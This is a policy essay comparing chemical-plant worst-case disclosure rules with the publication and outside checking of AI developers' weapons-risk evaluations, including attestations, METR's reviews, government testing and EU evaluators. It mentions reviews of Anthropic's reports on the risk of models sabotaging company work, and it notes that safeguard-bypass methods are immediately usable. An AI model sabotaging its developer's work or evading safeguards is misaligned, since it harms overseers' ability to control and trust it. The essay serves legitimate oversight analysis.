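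Several commenters on the proposal complained that the Department of Justice and EPA had not quantified the risk or the benefit. In the final rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the agencies replied that they lacked the data to do so. They still decided against putting everything online, because a deliberate release would probably do much more harm than an accident and the risk would begin immediately, while the safety benefits would take time.

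A rough calculation shows how much this decision depended on unknown numbers. Accidents killed 6.6 people a year. If publication prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would save 0.66 lives a year. But if it also raised the yearly probability of an attack as deadly as Bhopal (3,000 deaths) by 0.66 / 3,000, or about one in 4,500, the expected deaths would cancel out that saving. The tenth is invented, and the calculation ignores injuries, but nobody in 2000 could have said whether the real increase in risk was above or below one in 4,500.

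### How the reading rooms worked

Under the final rule, anyone could read the analyses on paper in at least 50 federal reading rooms. Visitors had to show photo identification and sign in, according to the EPA and Department of Justice's fact sheet on the rule, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000). They could take notes by hand but could not make copies. They could see the files for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, as well as the files for plants near their home or workplace.

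At the limit of ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 files. The limit made it very hard to rebuild the database, but it did little to stop someone who already had a few targets in mind, beyond requiring them to identify themselves. The Department of Justice accepted that people could post their notes online, but thought this less dangerous because typing up notes takes time and readers would trust notes less than an official document.

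The government also set up a system that told people whether an address might be within reach of a worst-case release. A parent could enter a school's address and get an answer without seeing any plant's analysis. The system gave residents the fact that mattered most to them without giving attackers an easy way to rank targets.

Federal, state and local officials kept full access for official use. They could tell the public what an analysis contained, but could face fines of up to $1 million for deliberately handing out copies of the restricted pages or publishing national rankings of plants. A plant could publish its own analysis without restriction. Congress was therefore trying to control the release of the information in a convenient format more than the underlying facts.

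Neither side was satisfied. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) argued that activists would probably post the information online and help terrorists choose targets. Right-to-know campaigners' central argument, made in MapCruzin's *RTK or Left-To-Wonder?*, was that keeping the information offline does nothing to make the plants less dangerous.

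### What happened afterwards

The EPA took risk management plans off its website after the attacks of September 2001. The Obama administration required plants to disclose more to the public in 2017, the first Trump administration repealed those requirements in 2019, and the Biden administration restored them in 2024. Starting in May 2027, the 2024 rule would require plants to give people information about chemical hazards on request, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

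In February 2026 the EPA proposed to repeal that duty too. It would instead publish a fixed list of information through an online tool that has no map and can be searched only by county or plant name. The National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that the agency justified these limits as a balance between public access and plant security. On 7 August, the law firm Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal.

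The reading rooms still exist after all these changes. There were 55 in late 2025, still with a limit of ten plants a month, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Seeks to Renew Chemical Accident Data Reporting Rules* (2025).

About 25 years of restricted access have produced little evidence about whether the restriction was right. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026). The EPA cites this fall as evidence that the older rules worked well enough. But the fall provides almost no evidence about the effect of disclosure, because technology, other safety rules and the number of plants may all have changed. At most, it shows that accidents can fall while the public has only limited access to the worst-case analyses.

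The evidence on misuse is also weak. No terrorists are known to have used one of these analyses to attack an American plant. The restrictions may have prevented such an attack, or terrorists may not have wanted the information.

Even complete publication would have left out some dangers. In 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser plant in West, Texas, killed 15 people and destroyed more than 150 buildings, including three schools (The New Lede, *Proposed EPA rollbacks would put communities at greater risk for chemical disasters*). The plant didn't have to analyse the worst case for ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded, because it wasn't on the EPA's list. Similarly, an AI developer can publish every detail of its tests without revealing a danger it never tested for.

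### Where the comparison with AI fails

People who live near a chemical plant can press it to store less of a dangerous chemical, and they can plan how to evacuate. An attack that an AI model made possible could happen anywhere, so no local group is in the same position, and the public has to act through customers, legislators and regulators. Publishing a model's weapons evaluation therefore probably produces less direct pressure than publishing a plant's worst-case analysis.

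A chemical plant's worst-case analysis helps an attacker choose a target, but he still has to reach the plant, and guards can stop him. A correct answer to a question about a dangerous procedure makes him more capable, and he can use it wherever he has a laboratory. If the procedure is biological, the harm could also spread much further than a chemical release.

Limiting how many files each person can read makes less sense for AI than for chemical plants. The limits work there because much of the hazard comes from being able to compare thousands of plants. There are only a few leading AI developers, and an attacker might need just one of their reports.

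The department's view of safety systems also doesn't apply to AI models. It considered these systems the least sensitive part of the analysis because knowing that a tank has a wall around it doesn't remove the wall. But someone who learns how to get past an AI model's safeguards can use that knowledge immediately.

The most important difference is what officials receive. The EPA and local emergency planners could read every analysis, so officials still had the information when the public lost convenient access to it. Cal OES and the DFS office have no general right to see the details that a developer leaves out of a published weapons evaluation. Secrecy therefore weakens accountability more in California and New York than it did under the chemical law.

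### The case for fuller publication

Supporters of fuller publication usually argue that developers have reason to understate risk, that outsiders can catch the resulting errors only by testing the developers' claims, and that summaries don't contain enough detail for such tests. They add that regulators can't replace this scrutiny. If they are right, and the benefit of publishing the details outweighs the added danger, developers should publish them.

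The claim that developers have an incentive to understate risks has plenty of support. A developer that finds a dangerous ability may have to pay for stronger safeguards or delay a release. McCaslin and colleagues compare developers with companies that misled the public about safety, such as Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before withdrawing the drug.

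These examples come from famous scandals, so they show that companies sometimes hide danger but not how often. AI developers have also published findings that look bad for them, such as Anthropic's estimate that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A company might also exaggerate the danger, because a model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, and public alarm can lead to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That possibility gives readers another reason to check a developer's claims instead of taking its word.

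The Volkswagen case supports independent testing more than it supports publication. Researchers caught the company by measuring emissions from its cars on the road. More detailed reports would not have helped them, because the company had rigged the underlying tests. Similarly, a published answer key won't reveal that a developer tested a weaker version of its model.

There is good evidence that outsiders find errors and omissions when they have enough information. Reed and colleagues needed only three people to show that Google had left out the human scores that made Gemini 2.5 Pro's results worrying. Such errors are likely to recur because, as McCaslin and colleagues note, several teams often produce a model report together under commercial pressure.

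One objection is that hardly anyone will look at the disclosed information. The EPA found that local committees held records on about 560,000 sites but received only about 3,500 public requests a year for information about hazardous chemicals, or one for every 160 sites. Very few people attended the plants' public meetings about worst-case scenarios, even when personally invited.

However, a few skilled readers can interpret the data for everyone else. An environmental group's website, Scorecard, used the public emissions data to rank factories and explained the health effects of their chemicals. Scorecard got more than half a million page views a month, while a site with the raw data got 240,000 searches a year. A few specialists could likewise read the tables in weapons evaluations and write about them for a much larger audience.

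Outsiders don't always need hazardous details to find a problem. Reed and colleagues, for example, compared published scores with published human results. Public accountability is therefore a strong reason for developers to publish test conditions and comparisons, but a weaker reason to publish the questions.

Summaries are a problem because the developer chooses what goes into them. McCaslin and colleagues warn about reports that only give results with safeguards on, which can make a model look safer than it would be if someone bypassed them. They also describe how OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when testing o3. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't interpret the new score unless the developer explains it properly.

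A better summary would fix both problems without revealing anything dangerous. But supporters of publication are right that it could not show whether the test covers the steps that would actually stop an attacker. To judge that, somebody has to see the full threat model and the questions, but a specialist can do so in private.

The chemical law offers some evidence that regulators can't replace public scrutiny. Almost 80% of the serious accidents the EPA counted happened at plants already subject to a federal accident-prevention standard. Many state and local officials also refused to obtain the worst-case analyses, which they had a legal right to see, because they feared the penalties for disclosing them, even though those penalties applied only to deliberate disclosure.

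This evidence is less relevant to the AI Office, which employs specialists and can demand far more information than a newspaper can. Outsiders may still notice things it misses, but European regulators can do much of the checking that publishing hazardous details would let outsiders do. In California and New York, officials start from roughly the same published reports as everyone else, so the case for publishing more is stronger there, at least until the states get a better confidential channel.

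Supporters of disclosure have the most trouble showing that the benefit outweighs the danger. The Department of Justice and the EPA couldn't show this for chemical plants, even with records of real accidents and years of experience with similar databases. It's also a mistake to look for one answer for a whole report, since the balance is different for publishing the size of a trial than for publishing an answer key.

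### The case for withholding

The argument for secrecy starts from the fact that nobody can undo publication. This was one reason the EPA and Department of Justice didn't let visitors take copies out of the reading rooms. Anyone could have scanned a copy and posted it online, and the government could not have recalled it. By contrast, a developer that wrongly keeps a detail secret can still publish it later.

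Keeping a detail secret can also do permanent harm. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights because it has misread its own biological tests, and outsiders would have caught the mistake if they had seen the details. People will already have downloaded the model by the time anyone notices. The risk of permanent harm is therefore a reason to have someone else check the details before release, and isn't by itself a reason to let the developer keep them secret. It is still a reason to have them checked in private first, because they can be published later.

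The developer may also never use that option. Neither state requires a developer to reconsider an old redaction, and staff who have moved on to the next model have little reason to do so.

A second reason for secrecy is that one capable misuser is enough to cause harm, so the size of the audience matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in ten million has both the wish and the ability to misuse a certain detail. If a million people read it, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is about 10%. With 20 reviewers, the chance is about one in 500,000, even before anyone screens them. Sharing a detail with a small group can therefore be reasonable when publishing it is not.

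The weak point in this argument is the word "capable". People with the skill to use a detail can often work it out themselves, so publication matters most for those who lack little besides that detail. One critic of the chemical rule similarly objected that terrorists could also use baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities to plan an attack. The Department of Justice and EPA replied that the worst-case analyses gave details beyond a head count, including the area and kinds of buildings affected, and that an attacker could turn the plant itself into a weapon.

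That reply is reasonable, and developers who withhold a detail should have to give one like it, explaining what the detail would let an attacker do that he couldn't do before. Such an explanation is easy to give for a corrected laboratory procedure but seems impossible for the number of hours experts spent on a test.

Opponents of fuller publication also say that most readers need conclusions rather than methods. The EPA's evidence partly supports this, since far more people used Scorecard's rankings than the raw data. The address system in the 2000 rule was based on the same idea, that a parent, for example, wants to know whether a school is in danger rather than what wind speed was assumed.

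But Scorecard could produce its rankings only because the raw data were public. Readers who rely on a conclusion need someone outside the developer to check the methods behind it, because otherwise they are still taking the developer's word. The argument therefore justifies keeping the methods from most readers, but not all.

The two sides are therefore closer than they seem. Supporters of publication show that someone independent has to see the details, and opponents show that usually not everyone should. They still disagree about who bears the burden when no independent checker exists. McCaslin and colleagues expect the developer to find one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that some details may stay with the developer alone, in which case the public has to trust the company.

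### Testing a rule for publication

One possible rule that takes account of both arguments is that a developer should publish a detail if it would change a reader's judgement and would give an attacker little help. The developer should send any other detail to someone who can check it. The reader should be a competent outsider, such as a biologist who has worked on evaluations, because a general reader would not understand many of the details.

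The table tries the rule on details of several kinds.

| Detail | Would it change a competent reader's judgement? | Would it help an attacker? | What the rule implies | Is that sensible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual scores in a trial with ten chemists | Yes, they show whether the effect could be luck | Hardly | Publish, without names | Yes |
| Scores for four named laboratory techniques | Yes | Yes | Send to a checker | Partly: the scores can be public if the names are not |
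| Answer key to dangerous questions | Yes, if it contains errors | Yes | Send to a checker | Yes |
| Working method for bypassing a safeguard | A little, once readers know that it exists | Yes | Send to a checker | Yes, while the weakness remains |
| Layout of the software that displayed the questions | No | No | Send to a checker | No, it would waste the checker's time |
| Finding that a model gives expert-level help | Yes, more than anything else | Somewhat, by drawing attention | Possibly send to a checker | No, the public needs to know |

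The rule works well in easy cases, and many existing omissions are hard to defend under it. A developer could not use it to justify leaving out the size of a trial or the conditions under which experts took a test.

The developer should decide whether to publish details that neither inform readers nor help attackers, provided that it doesn't call them hazardous. If it did, a checker could receive thousands of pages and miss the few that matter.

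The last case is more serious, because a cautious developer could use the rule to hide the most important sentence in the report. The rule needs an exception for main conclusions, which a developer should publish in general terms even when they carry some attention hazard. The developer could delay the announcement briefly while it fixes a specific weakness, but it shouldn't keep the model on sale in the meantime without telling a regulator.

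Before withholding a detail, developers should also look for a safer version to publish. The 2000 address system did this for chemical plants by answering a resident's question without releasing the underlying data. In the fictional benchmark, a developer that published the group scores without naming the techniques could also publish one sentence from a checker who had seen the names, saying whether group A matters for weapons.

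Applying the rule to one detail at a time would miss details that are hazardous only in combination. The chemical data were dangerous largely because they were complete and easy to search. The Department of Justice worried much more about 15,000 comparable entries than about a single plant's summary. Developers should therefore compare each new detail with their own earlier reports and with what their rivals have published in a similar form.

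The rule doesn't settle who decides whether a detail adds "little" for an attacker. The developer will usually decide first, and it will be tempted to overestimate the danger of embarrassing details. The chemical law reduced this temptation because the government decided which parts of the analyses to restrict and applied the same categories to every plant. AI regulators could similarly list categories that developers should normally publish, such as sample sizes and test conditions, and ask for a specific reason when a developer withholds one.

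The second half of the rule is more demanding. A developer that withholds an answer key and sends it to nobody has followed only the first, more convenient half. In Europe, a developer can give the AI Office more samples than the Code requires. In California and New York, it could offer the answer key to a state office or a private specialist, but no law requires either to read it.

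## How outsiders can check claims the public cannot read

A developer that keeps an answer key secret can show it to a specialist, who can tell the public whether the published score is right. McCaslin and colleagues call such a statement an attestation. Under their STREAM standard, a report loses no marks for omitting a detail that the developer reasonably thinks the public shouldn't see, as long as the developer confirms that it gave the detail to an independent party and includes that party's attestation.

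STREAM is voluntary, so a developer can choose and pay its own reader, and quietly try another if it dislikes the first one's conclusions. Four of the eight people behind the standard worked at SecureBio or at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Developers would probably ask those two organisations for attestations, so those four people also have an interest in the idea.

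### An attestation for the benchmark example

Suppose the developer in the fictional benchmark, where the model scored 62 and the experts 41, publishes the four group scores without naming the techniques. An attestation might read:

> The developer asked us to review this benchmark. Two biologists on our staff read all 100 questions. We chose 40 of the model's answers at random, and the biologists marked them without seeing the answer key. They agreed with the developer's marks on 39. The technique in group A, where the model scored 23 out of 25, matters for making a biological weapon, and the techniques in groups C and D matter much less. We agree with the developer's decision to withhold the names of the techniques, the answer key and the exact prompts, but we think it should publish the experts' time limit, which it also withheld. We did not run the model, try its answers in a laboratory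 or look at other evaluations. The developer paid us a fixed fee. It checked this statement for confidential details but could not change our conclusions.

This is good evidence that the marking is sound. If ten of the developer's 100 marks were wrong, a random sample of 40 would contain at most one of them only about 4% of the time. Even if ten marks were wrong in the model's favour, its correct score would be 52, still well above the experts. The sentence about group A is more valuable because readers could not have learned from the scores that the model is nearly perfect at a technique that matters for weapons. The total of 62 therefore understates the problem.

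But the biologists only read files, so they would not know if the developer had tested a weaker version of the model than the one it released, or had left a more worrying test out of its report. They also do not say whether the developer set its danger threshold correctly.

Developers can change the risk thresholds that outsiders check models against. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. That threshold, CB-2, now covers only models that can replace scarce experts. An outsider could therefore truthfully attest that a model was below the current threshold even if it would have crossed the old one.

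STREAM suggests a partial remedy in an invented example, where a developer registers with an outside party, before the test, that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against a dangerous ability. If a threshold were too sensitive to publish, the outside party could keep it confidential and later confirm that the developer had not changed it. This would solve the earlier problem of a developer that describes its threshold only as "a major barrier" and then substitutes a harder one.

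### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the closest thing to an attestation in practice. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models could sabotage the company's work. Anthropic cut text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. For commercial information, this standard was stricter than California's, which allows redactions to protect trade secrets.

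Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR also obtained evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR (2026) later received an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that version contained five passages missing from the public one, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

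METR does not always agree with Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, based partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

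This disagreement is useful because METR judged the conclusion and the evidence separately. Saying only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have been true but misleading. METR also published two reviews, one of the original report and one of the expected corrections, and recommends the first, so Anthropic could not erase the criticism by correcting the text.

However, these METR reviews cover sabotage and automated research, not weapons. A reviewer could read the chapter on novel chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's Risk Reports in the same way. In a published report on one recent Risk Report, SecureBio writes that a weapons review would require all the non-public data behind the developer's judgement and answers to follow-up questions. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave outsiders an early version of the model to assess other risks, such as the model's ability to act on its own,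 but disclosed no outside assessment of the company's chemical and biological conclusions.

### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on catastrophic risk, gives outside reviewers fairly broad access. They see the whole report except for text that Anthropic is legally forbidden to share or must withhold to protect its legal rights. Anthropic says it will not withhold a passage from them merely because the passage is sensitive or might leak.

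Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly on the evidence, the reasoning and any disagreements with Anthropic. They also assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redacted passage is relevant to those disagreements. They may not reveal confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its board. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to veto reviewers and to request reviews. By mid-August the Trust had not requested one, according to The Next Web.

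Without such a request, a review is required only if two conditions are met: the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and it is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. Anthropic could therefore release a model that had crossed both of its weapons thresholds, redact most of the explanation, and have no duty under this rule to show any outsider the full version. Adding the weapons thresholds to the first condition would fix this.

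Review is also poorly timed for checking a new model. Risk Reports appear only every three to six months, and the required review does not cover system cards, so millions of people could be using a model before any reviewer comments on it.

### An error that reviewers would probably have missed

In August 2026, Anthropic corrected its own February assessment of weapons risk. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk with Anthropic's models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not considered these platforms when it wrote the February report. It now rates the risk in February as low instead of very low.

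An outside reviewer with the complete February report would not have learned about the gap in the filters' coverage, because the report didn't mention it. Asking Anthropic's staff which traffic the filters covered might have exposed the gap, but only if the staff had then checked the answer. Reviewers therefore need to be able to question staff and inspect systems as well as read documents.

Anthropic also found no clearly concerning misuse in the conversations, a claim the public cannot check. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the contractors had typed, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the others.

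An outsider could reread the 62 transcripts in a few days, but that would check only the last step. Checking what the search missed is harder. If 1,000 of the 133 million exchanges were dangerous, someone who read 10,000 at random would have only a 7% chance of finding any. A better test would be to add known dangerous conversations to the data and count how many the search flagged. An outsider could do this without reading many real conversations, and could publish the result as a single percentage.

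Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review part of the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident when a more abstract description would have been safe to publish. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. An AI reviewer can search far more material than a person can, and using one avoids showing hazardous material to more people. But a developer's own model is not independent of that developer, so its review is better used to find questions for human reviewers.

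### Testing by governments

Government institutes can test the model themselves, which catches errors that reading the assessment would not reveal. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, pay their own staff, so they do not need fees from developers. They can also hire people with security clearances. But developers give them early access to models voluntarily and can refuse it.

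The British institute has tested models for chemical and biological ability since its first year. In its *Advanced AI evaluations* update of May 2024, it reported that several leading models answered more than 600 private questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It identified the models only by colour. This avoided telling attackers which model to use, but readers could not compare the results with a particular developer's claims.

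Later that year the two countries' institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, both with results in biology. Naming the models made the reports much more useful as checks. The testers warned that they had limited time and resources, so a reassuring result was weak evidence that the models were safe.

More recent American tests are harder to use because the White House's August framework lets both sides keep the results secret. Forkast reports that the framework also excludes models with open weights, which would leave out the releases where an early check matters most.

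A government test counts as an attestation only if the public knows at least the model's name, the test dates, whether safeguards were on, and whether the results support the developer's claim. A test is worse than no test if an agreement lets the developer mention it but bars the testing institute from describing the result, because the developer can then cite the test to reassure the public and nobody can contradict it.

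### Independent evaluators under the EU Code

The European Commission's Code of Practice normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, including for weapons risk. The developer appoints the evaluators and must give them adequate time, computing power and information, as well as access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most risks. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 took at most six business days, although SecureBio already had its benchmarks ready.

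Secrecy can also protect the evaluator. The developer is not allowed to store or analyse the questions and answers from an evaluator's test without permission, so the evaluator can use its own hazardous questions without giving the developer a copy or letting it train a later model on them.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could exploit the second exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, but it would have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office in its Model Report.

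Evaluators must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see, but they keep control over the publication of their findings. They can also take concerns directly to the AI Office. The Code's non-retaliation wording protects "any person" who gives the Office information acquired through work for the signatory, which is wide enough to cover an outside evaluator. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors' staff, and a confidentiality agreement can't override it when someone properly reports a violation of the AI Act. The directive helps less when the evaluator only thinks that the developer has judged the evidence badly.

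The table compares the routes that are already available.

| Route | Who chooses and pays | What the checker may publish | Can the developer block it? | Is it binding? | Does it reach weapons evaluations? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STREAM attestation | The developer chooses, and may pay | A statement without the hazardous details | Yes, by not asking for one | No | Yes, it was designed for them |
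| Review of Anthropic's Risk Reports | Anthropic chooses, with the Trust's approval | Anything except confidential information | Usually, unless the Trust asks or both conditions hold | Only as company policy | It can, but the compulsory trigger ignores them |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The governments choose the testers and pay them | What they agree with the developer | Yes, by refusing access | No | Yes |
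| EU Code evaluators | The developer chooses and supplies the resources | Their findings, except confidential information | Only under the two exceptions | Signatories commit to it, under a binding law | Yes |

### Pledges and audits still to come

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. No law requires either company to keep evaluators on site.

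An embedded evaluator could solve problems that the other routes leave open. She could watch the tests, notice if the report left any out, and check whether the model tested was the one released. She could read the answer key on the developer's own computers, so no copy would leave. But she would work beside the people she was judging, and the company could presumably end the arrangement. Amodei's essay was about the pace of AI development, so whether embedded evaluators see weapons tests will depend on the terms each company agrees to. Those terms should let the evaluator disclose publicly that she was refused something, even if she can't say what.

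Outside audits would be a more formal check. Illinois's SB 315 provides for them from 2028, and New York's proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would require them too. How much an audit reveals about weapons risk depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor who checks only whether the developer followed its own framework might confirm that it ran a biological test, compared the score with its threshold and kept the records, even if the test contained the wrong questions.

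Two California proposals from 2025 concern the outsiders who check AI developers. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Participation was voluntary, and the legal protection would have given developers a reason to seek scrutiny but also to pick the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and limits on their ties to the companies they audit. Rules like these would make an audit more trustworthy, but neither proposal required developers to submit their weapons evaluations for audit.

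The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also includes an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which NDTV Profit reports is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The companies could satisfy such a clause with a general audit of controls in which the auditor never opens a weapons evaluation. The promise would be much stronger if they agreed that the auditor would employ biologists and publish an opinion on each withheld result.

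### Why a checker's statement may still be weak

Most outside reviewers depend on the developer for something. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free use of their models, and a company could deny it access after a critical review. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers with a financial interest in the company. One example it gives of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue depends "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a team that earned 80% of its income from them might qualify. A fixed budget from a government or an industry-wide fee would protect reviewers' independence better than a contract the developer can decline to renew.

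A reviewer can lack independence for reasons other than money. *SecureBio*, an online profile of the organisation, lists three tests that SecureBio helped develop and that Anthropic used to assess Claude Mythos Preview. If SecureBio then reviewed Anthropic's conclusions, it would partly be judging its own tests. Its review could still be honest, but a second reviewer would be more likely to notice a flaw in the questions.

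Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few people are qualified, even though the work requires only a few. If six developers each release four major models a year, and two specialists each spend 20 working days on every model, the reviews take 960 working days a year, or between four and five people full time. It is hard to find even five people who understand both weapons-relevant biology and AI testing, have no ties to the developers, and are willing to put their names to a public judgement.

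Some outsiders have the background to check these claims. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks and a former US defence official responsible for chemical and biological programmes, reviewed Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse before its release. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, he calls the findings "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI models. His reaction is evidence that the threat is serious. To serve as an attestation, it would also need to state what underlying material he saw and whether Anthropic described it accurately.

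Security clearances make the shortage of qualified reviewers worse. Many cleared specialists need their government's permission before publishing anything related to their secret work. The specialists best able to judge a test of an AI model's nuclear risks may therefore be less free than other reviewers to describe it.

Confidentiality agreements can also distort a reviewer's statement without making any sentence in it false. Anthropic's policy gives examples of what reviewers must keep confidential, such as a model's size and cost, but the list is open-ended. If the developer decides after the review that a damaging fact is confidential, the reviewer can publish only a vaguer criticism. Reviewers could protect themselves by agreeing beforehand on which categories of information are confidential and stating in the attestation how many passages the developer made them remove.

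Even free and well-informed experts can disagree, as the biosecurity board did when it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper, so a single reviewer's approval may depend on whom the developer chose. Having two reviewers work separately and publishing any disagreement would help. STREAM already recommends that developers report notable disagreements about what the results mean, and the same rule would suit attestations.

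Each extra reviewer is another person who knows the hazardous details. A few reviewers working on the developer's systems can check most claims. Only someone judging whether the test covers the right dangers needs the full threat model, and nobody needs a copy of the whole file to take away.
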